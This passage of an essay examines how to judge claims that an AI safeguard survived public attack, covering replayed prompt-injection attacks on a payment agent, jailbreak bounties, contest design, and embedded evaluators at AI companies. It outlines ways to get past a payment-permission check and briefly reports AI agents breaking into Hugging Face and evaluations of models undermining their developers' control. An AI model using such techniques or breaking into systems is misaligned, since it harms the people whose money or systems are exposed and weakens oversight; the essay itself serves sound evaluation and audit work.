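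The judges' results against the payment log are harder to excuse. One judge found 99.1 per cent of the forbidden payments that the log confirmed, while the other found 64.4 per cent and missed 3,356. None of this changes the main result, because Uchibeke used the log to count payments, not the judges' opinions. But the count could have been unreliable if he had needed a model to decide what happened.

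He had also planned to have people label about 300 replays and to compare their labels with the judges' answers, but he did not finish this before publishing. The missing labels matter little for counting payments, but people could have judged whether any permitted payments seemed fraudulent, which no other part of the study addressed.

### Whether a replayed attack is still adaptive

Participants in APort's contest could read the agent's replies and change their approach, so their attacks were at least partly adaptive when they wrote them, although nobody had shown them the policy. When Uchibeke sent the saved texts to 14 models six months later, the attacks were static.

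Replaying the whole conversation does not solve this problem, because an attacker's third message may answer a question that the original model asked but the new one did not. A person would notice and write something else, but a replay sends the recorded message anyway. Jain and colleagues found that recorded attacks seldom worked on a different model, and Uchibeke's results fit that pattern. Of the 73 attacks that defeated at least one model when he replayed the full conversation, 33 defeated only one, and none defeated more than five of the 14 models.

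The 0.18 per cent failure rate without the check is therefore probably lower than it would be against attackers who could adapt to each model. The comparison between check and no check is fairer, since both were tested on the same texts. But most of those texts tried to persuade the model, by claiming authority or just asking for a transfer, and persuading the model does not change the check's list of permitted recipients. An attacker who had read the code might try unusual spellings of a permitted recipient, or a series of small payments that are each harmless alone. Uchibeke acknowledges that attacks using odd inputs or sequences of actions were underrepresented.

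Replays are still useful for checking patches, and they let researchers compare models on identical material.

### An average is not the best attacker

An upper bound on a success rate applies only to further attempts of the same kind by similar people. A bound of 0.38 per cent means up to 38 successes in another 10,000 sessions like APort's. It doesn't apply to attacks by a professional thief who would never have entered a contest with a $6,500 prize fund.

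The bounty on Anthropic's two-stage filter drew 569,000 attempts, none of which produced a universal jailbreak. If the attempts were all independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below one in 189,000. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, however. The calculation was correct for the bounty's participants, but the experts were not a random sample of them.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Most real attackers know less. But some have more skill, time or money than the participants in a $40,000 contest, so the rates are an upper bound only for attackers with similar ability and resources.

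A low average success rate also matters less to an attacker who has found an email that works, because he can reuse it instead of choosing at random from all the emails people have tried. If 999 emails in a thousand fail and the other one always works, the average success rate is 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who knows which one works succeeds every time.

### Which figures to publish

Suppose 30 people sent the 300 emails that version 1.0 received. One of them sent four invoices in the landlord's name with four different account numbers, and the assistant paid them all. Two others each collected one payment for a company whose name differed by a letter from the electricity supplier's. The engineer could publish the following:

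| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Breaks per email | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Attackers with at least one break | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Distinct breaks | 2 |
| Most breaks by one attacker | 4 |
| Effort before the first break | 6 emails and 3 hours by the attacker who found it |

This table is more useful to the director than "2 per cent" because he learns from it that one attacker in ten got money out of the assistant, that two repairs might stop all six attacks, and that the first success took someone a morning. The engineer should also publish how she grouped the distinct breaks, so that others can dispute the grouping.

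Effort to first break is hard to average because most people never reach one. If the engineer averages only over the three who succeeded, she leaves out 27 people who may have worked longer and found nothing. She can instead report the share of attackers who had succeeded after one, ten and fifty emails, along with how many were still trying at each point. The organisers of the 2025 competition similarly reported results after one, ten and a hundred attacks.

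For version 1.1, which nobody broke, most of the table would be zeros. The engineer can still publish how many people made a serious attempt, how many hours they spent, what they knew about the check, and the upper bound on each person's chance of breaking it. If 12 people tried, that bound is 22 per cent. She can also report the longest unsuccessful effort, for example 40 hours by someone who had read the code, as the minimum time that person would have needed to break the check.

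## What a challenge run by the policy's author still leaves unproven

Suppose the engineer runs her challenge as well as anyone could. She freezes version 1.1, counts breaks from the bank statement, offers good prizes and publishes an honest upper bound. The director still has to take her word for a lot. The engineer chose which assistant strangers could attack and which parts of it they could reach. She could also have run the same challenge in the spring, got bad results and told nobody.

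### Which roles change hands

In an open challenge, outsiders always write the attacks, which is one of the five roles in a test. The organiser can give outsiders the other four roles too, but usually keeps them. In the table, "organisers" means Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Role | AntiBombGPT | Anthropic's 2025 demonstration | Gray Swan's 2025 competition | APort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
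| Policy and target | Wang's group | Anthropic | Organisers, using 22 models from AI companies | APort |
| Attacks | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Criteria | Wang's group, which changed them several times | Anthropic | Organisers | APort |
| Judging | Wang's group | An automated grader, then Anthropic | Programs and model panels, with appeals to a person at the UK institute | APort's program |
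| Publishing | Wang's group | Anthropic | Organisers | APort's founder, with the replay data |

In each of the AntiBombGPT, Anthropic and APort challenges, one group did everything except write the attacks. Wang's group and Anthropic still announced that strangers had beaten their defences. Readers need little trust in the organiser to believe such an announcement, just as they need little to believe the engineer's report of a failed self-test. They need much more to believe a report that nobody succeeded, because that result depends on every choice the organiser made.

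Whoever runs a challenge also chooses which parts of the system attackers are paid to beat. When AntiBombGPT was upgraded to version 2.0, Wang's group cancelled the $50 prize for harmful text that the output filter missed, according to the *AntiBombGPT Challenge* page. Nobody had claimed that prize, so the group had no failure to hide. But the filter stayed in the system, and attackers no longer earned a prize for beating it alone.

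Gray Swan's competition separated the roles most clearly, since the organisers set the criteria for models that other companies had built. However, Gray Swan (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as supporters, and the targets included models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Schneier's case against contests

Cryptographers argued about such challenges long before anyone attacked a chatbot. In "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests", an essay in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (1998), Schneier wrote that contests are a terrible way to demonstrate security and gave three reasons.

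He thought most contests were unfair because organisers often hide the design and accept only one kind of success. A cryptanalyst normally assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key, and counts any weakness as a result, even one with no practical use. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to decrypt it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL by several methods.

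He also objected that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest may all try the same things, and they may not be competent, so their effort does not add up to 1,000 hours of analysis.

Lastly, he thought prizes were poor incentives. At $125 an hour for a competent cryptanalyst, $10,000 pays for two weeks, which is too little time even to read the code. Skilled people would rather do paid work, or attack something interesting enough to publish a paper about.

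Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who broke into his home and stole a book. If nobody did, that would not prove the house was secure. Capable burglars might not have heard about the offer, or one might have forged the deeds to the house instead, or got in, looked around and decided to return when there was something more valuable to take. A reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1998) applied this last possibility to product contests as a fourth objection, that a contestant who finds a flaw may keep quiet until the product is on sale.

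### Which objections survive

Organisers can largely remove the complaint about hidden designs by publishing them. Wang's group let attackers see its filters, and Madry's group eventually released its classifier's weights. Narrow definitions of success are harder to avoid, since even published rules can exclude a serious attack. Telegram's rules, for example, gave no prize for forged messages.

Schneier addressed this in his own contest. His company offered $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, a cipher it had helped to design, and did not define what a winning attack had to achieve. The most successful attack would win, however modest, so the designers could not keep the money by ruling that nothing counted as a break. But a contest like this cannot produce a passing result either. The engineer could combine the two designs by using the bank statement to count breaks and offering a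 separate prize for the most damaging discovery outside her criteria. For example, a bill from the landlord for ten times the rent might win that prize.

Logs partly address the objection about uncontrolled analysis, because they can show how many people tried, for how long and how similar their ideas were. The dates of the attacks matter too. APort's event ran from March to August 2026, but Uchibeke reports that 97.7 per cent of the attacks arrived between 6 and 12 March, so calling it a six-month challenge would greatly exaggerate the effort.

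However, a log records only what attackers chose to do. If all of them imitate the landlord, nobody tests the payment queue. The engineer cannot order volunteers to test it, but she can offer a larger prize for breaks that involve it.

Low pay remains a problem. At Schneier's 1998 rate, the estimated 4,720 hours in Anthropic's invited bounty would have cost $590,000, more than six times what the company paid. Prizes still attract capable people. Attackers defeated Anthropic's public demonstration within a week. Prizes may attract such people more easily than in Schneier's day, because trying to trick a chatbot takes less training than cryptanalysis. But the experts who beat one of Anthropic's later filters were working outside its bounty.

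An organiser can sometimes detect a successful attack that the attacker doesn't report. The engineer sees every false payment, whether or not the sender claims a prize. With a chatbot, she would have to grade every chat, and participants in Gray Swan's later competition requested a verdict on only about a quarter of their chats. If attackers can download the model, they can test attacks without the organiser seeing them. A careful thief could also use the challenge to learn that the permission check ignores small spelling differences, then wait to exploit this against the real bank account.

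Publishing the attacks and verdicts lets other people correct the judging, but readers have to trust that the release is complete. Uchibeke started with 4,750 attempts and disclosed removing 372 empty ones and seven that contained personal information. These removals are small and sensible, but if another organiser removed seven successful attacks and described them the same way, readers couldn't tell from the released file.

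Schneier was right that an unclaimed prize proves very little by itself, but he went too far if he meant that surviving a challenge can never be evidence. He judged ciphers by how much analysis they had received, and a challenge provides analysis when capable people spend months on a fully disclosed design. He made exceptions for a few contests, including the factoring challenges run by the company RSA, because researchers already wanted to work on those problems.

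### Organisers with something to sell

A company that runs challenges for others can also have its own product to promote. In September 2024, Gray Swan held a jailbreaking championship with $40,000 in bounties. Gray Swan's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024) listed Gray Swan itself among the companies whose models would take part, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and four others.

If contestants had broken the rival models in minutes and Gray Swan's model last, Gray Swan could have used the result to advertise its model. As the organiser, it also sees every attack first, so it could train its own model or filter on them before its competitors had read them, and then do well in the next contest.

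Some features of the 2025 competition reduce this risk. Gray Swan hid the models' names from contestants, so they could not go easy on a favourite, and government institutes helped judge the results. But Gray Swan knew which model was which, so hiding the names did not restrain the organiser. A stricter arrangement would keep the organiser's own products out of the ranking or let an outside body run that part of the contest. APort's conflict of interest was more direct because it ran a challenge against its own product, as its founder disclosed.

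An organiser that sells a product may be as good a judge as one that doesn't, because it may understand attacks better and has a reputation to lose. But customers who read its rankings should know what it sells.

### Outside judges, outside rules and paid evaluators

The engineer could start by letting an outside judge decide doubtful cases, such as the payment in the director's queue. The judge would still be applying the engineer's criteria to a target she chose. He would also need to be involved from the beginning. The US AI Safety Institute joined Gray Swan's competition as a co-judge on 2 April 2025, four days before submissions closed.

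A third party that writes the rules can do more. Suppose the firm's bank wrote one set of criteria for all its customers' payment assistants and counted any transfer to an unapproved account as a failure. The engineer could not exclude the landlord trick by redefining what counts as a break, and the director could compare her assistant with other firms'. But the bank might miss risks specific to this firm, and it would have its own interest in avoiding refunds for stolen money.

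A paid evaluator can fill the gaps that volunteers leave. The firm can give her the code, let her question the engineer and ask her to examine the queue. She earns her fee even if she finds nothing, so she can spend a week on an unpromising idea. The disadvantage is that she probably wants the firm to hire her again.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have measured what happens when an auditor depends on the company it audits. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who measured pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

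The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a certificate from the regulator, had to renew it every two years, and could lose it for inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, an audit often cost less than the measurements it required, which suggests that auditors did not take all of them.

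Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed half of them under new terms:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit
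- an independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate those repeat readings showed them to be

Towards the end, the same agency also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new terms, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

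Duflo and colleagues also compared reports by auditors who worked under both systems at once. The same people still reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them and somebody might check their work. Random assignment also avoids the main problem with the comparisons from education and criminology, where better programmes or better delivery might explain some of the gap.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

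Security tests are harder to check than pollution readings. An inspector can revisit the same pipe two weeks later, but a search that found no break is harder to repeat. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that suits this problem better, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports the change. A firm could do this by hiding a known flaw in one of the systems it gives an evaluator, as the engineer can do with her old permission check.

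### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An evaluator who works inside an AI company could check much of what outsiders must otherwise trust the organiser to report. She could confirm which version attackers faced, look for abandoned rounds and read the chats that nobody submitted. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same.

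Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for evaluators' access or reports and no settled way to fund them.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture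 may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a customer relationship to protect.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic published in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

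SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish. If SecureBio publishes nothing after a review, readers cannot assume that it found nothing wrong.

In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argued that, given this estimate, no one could be confident in Anthropic's milder assessment of its new model. The two assessments concerned different models, though he considered the models reasonably close in ability. Without METR's figure, he would have had only the company's account to work from.

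### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI named four research organisations as assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

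The terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give Apollo some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. By contrast, OpenAI's early biology bounties required participants to keep every finding secret.

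In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said the pilot fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

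Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an employee who has heard the story may hesitate to tell an assessor about a failed test.

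Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and that METR's assessment will cover less than METR had proposed. The magazine has its own interest because its parent company is suing OpenAI.

Goodfire's role also differs from an ordinary auditor's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will use its own software to find faults during training and improve the models' behaviour, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This may make the models safer, but an organisation that reports on a model it helped to repair is partly assessing its own work.

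Access is of limited use without enough time to examine the material. METR staff and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Compared with Gujarat, and with a legal duty

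Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted most of the changes made in Gujarat. Both choose their own evaluators, and no independent agency repeats a random share of the evaluators' work. Anthropic pays Accenture, but has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier for METR to refuse to work with a company that demands too many redactions.

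At the end of November 2026, both companies' arrangements were still voluntary. The White House accord of September, in which they and four other companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, was still voluntary too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the accord signalled no government regulation for now.

A legal duty to commission an audit would stop a company from cancelling the arrangement after a bad report. But Gujarat already had such a duty when auditors there were reporting false readings, so the law would also have to specify who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the work.

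Companies can influence those rules too. According to a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic shared with Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. A company that helps write the law on its own audits has some of the engineer's original conflict of interest, although legislators can change the draft and opponents can argue against it in public.

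Independence doesn't make the testing easier, either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to use a test to learn about situations the test doesn't cover. Even an honest outsider with full access could still miss the landlord trick.

### A checklist for claims of survival

Someone who reads that a policy has survived public attack can ask:

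- Which exact version did people attack, and how does it differ from the one in use?
- What did the attackers know, and what could they reach?
- Who defined a break, and did the definition change after the challenge opened?
- Who judged doubtful cases, and could attackers appeal to somebody outside the company?
- How many capable people made a serious attempt, for how long, and did they find any flaw that the organiser had planted?
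- Is the success rate per attempt, per person or per forbidden behaviour, and does a zero come with an upper bound?
- Did the system still do its ordinary work during the challenge?
- Has the organiser published the attacks and verdicts, along with any earlier or abandoned rounds?
- Who paid the organiser and the judge, and what else do they sell?
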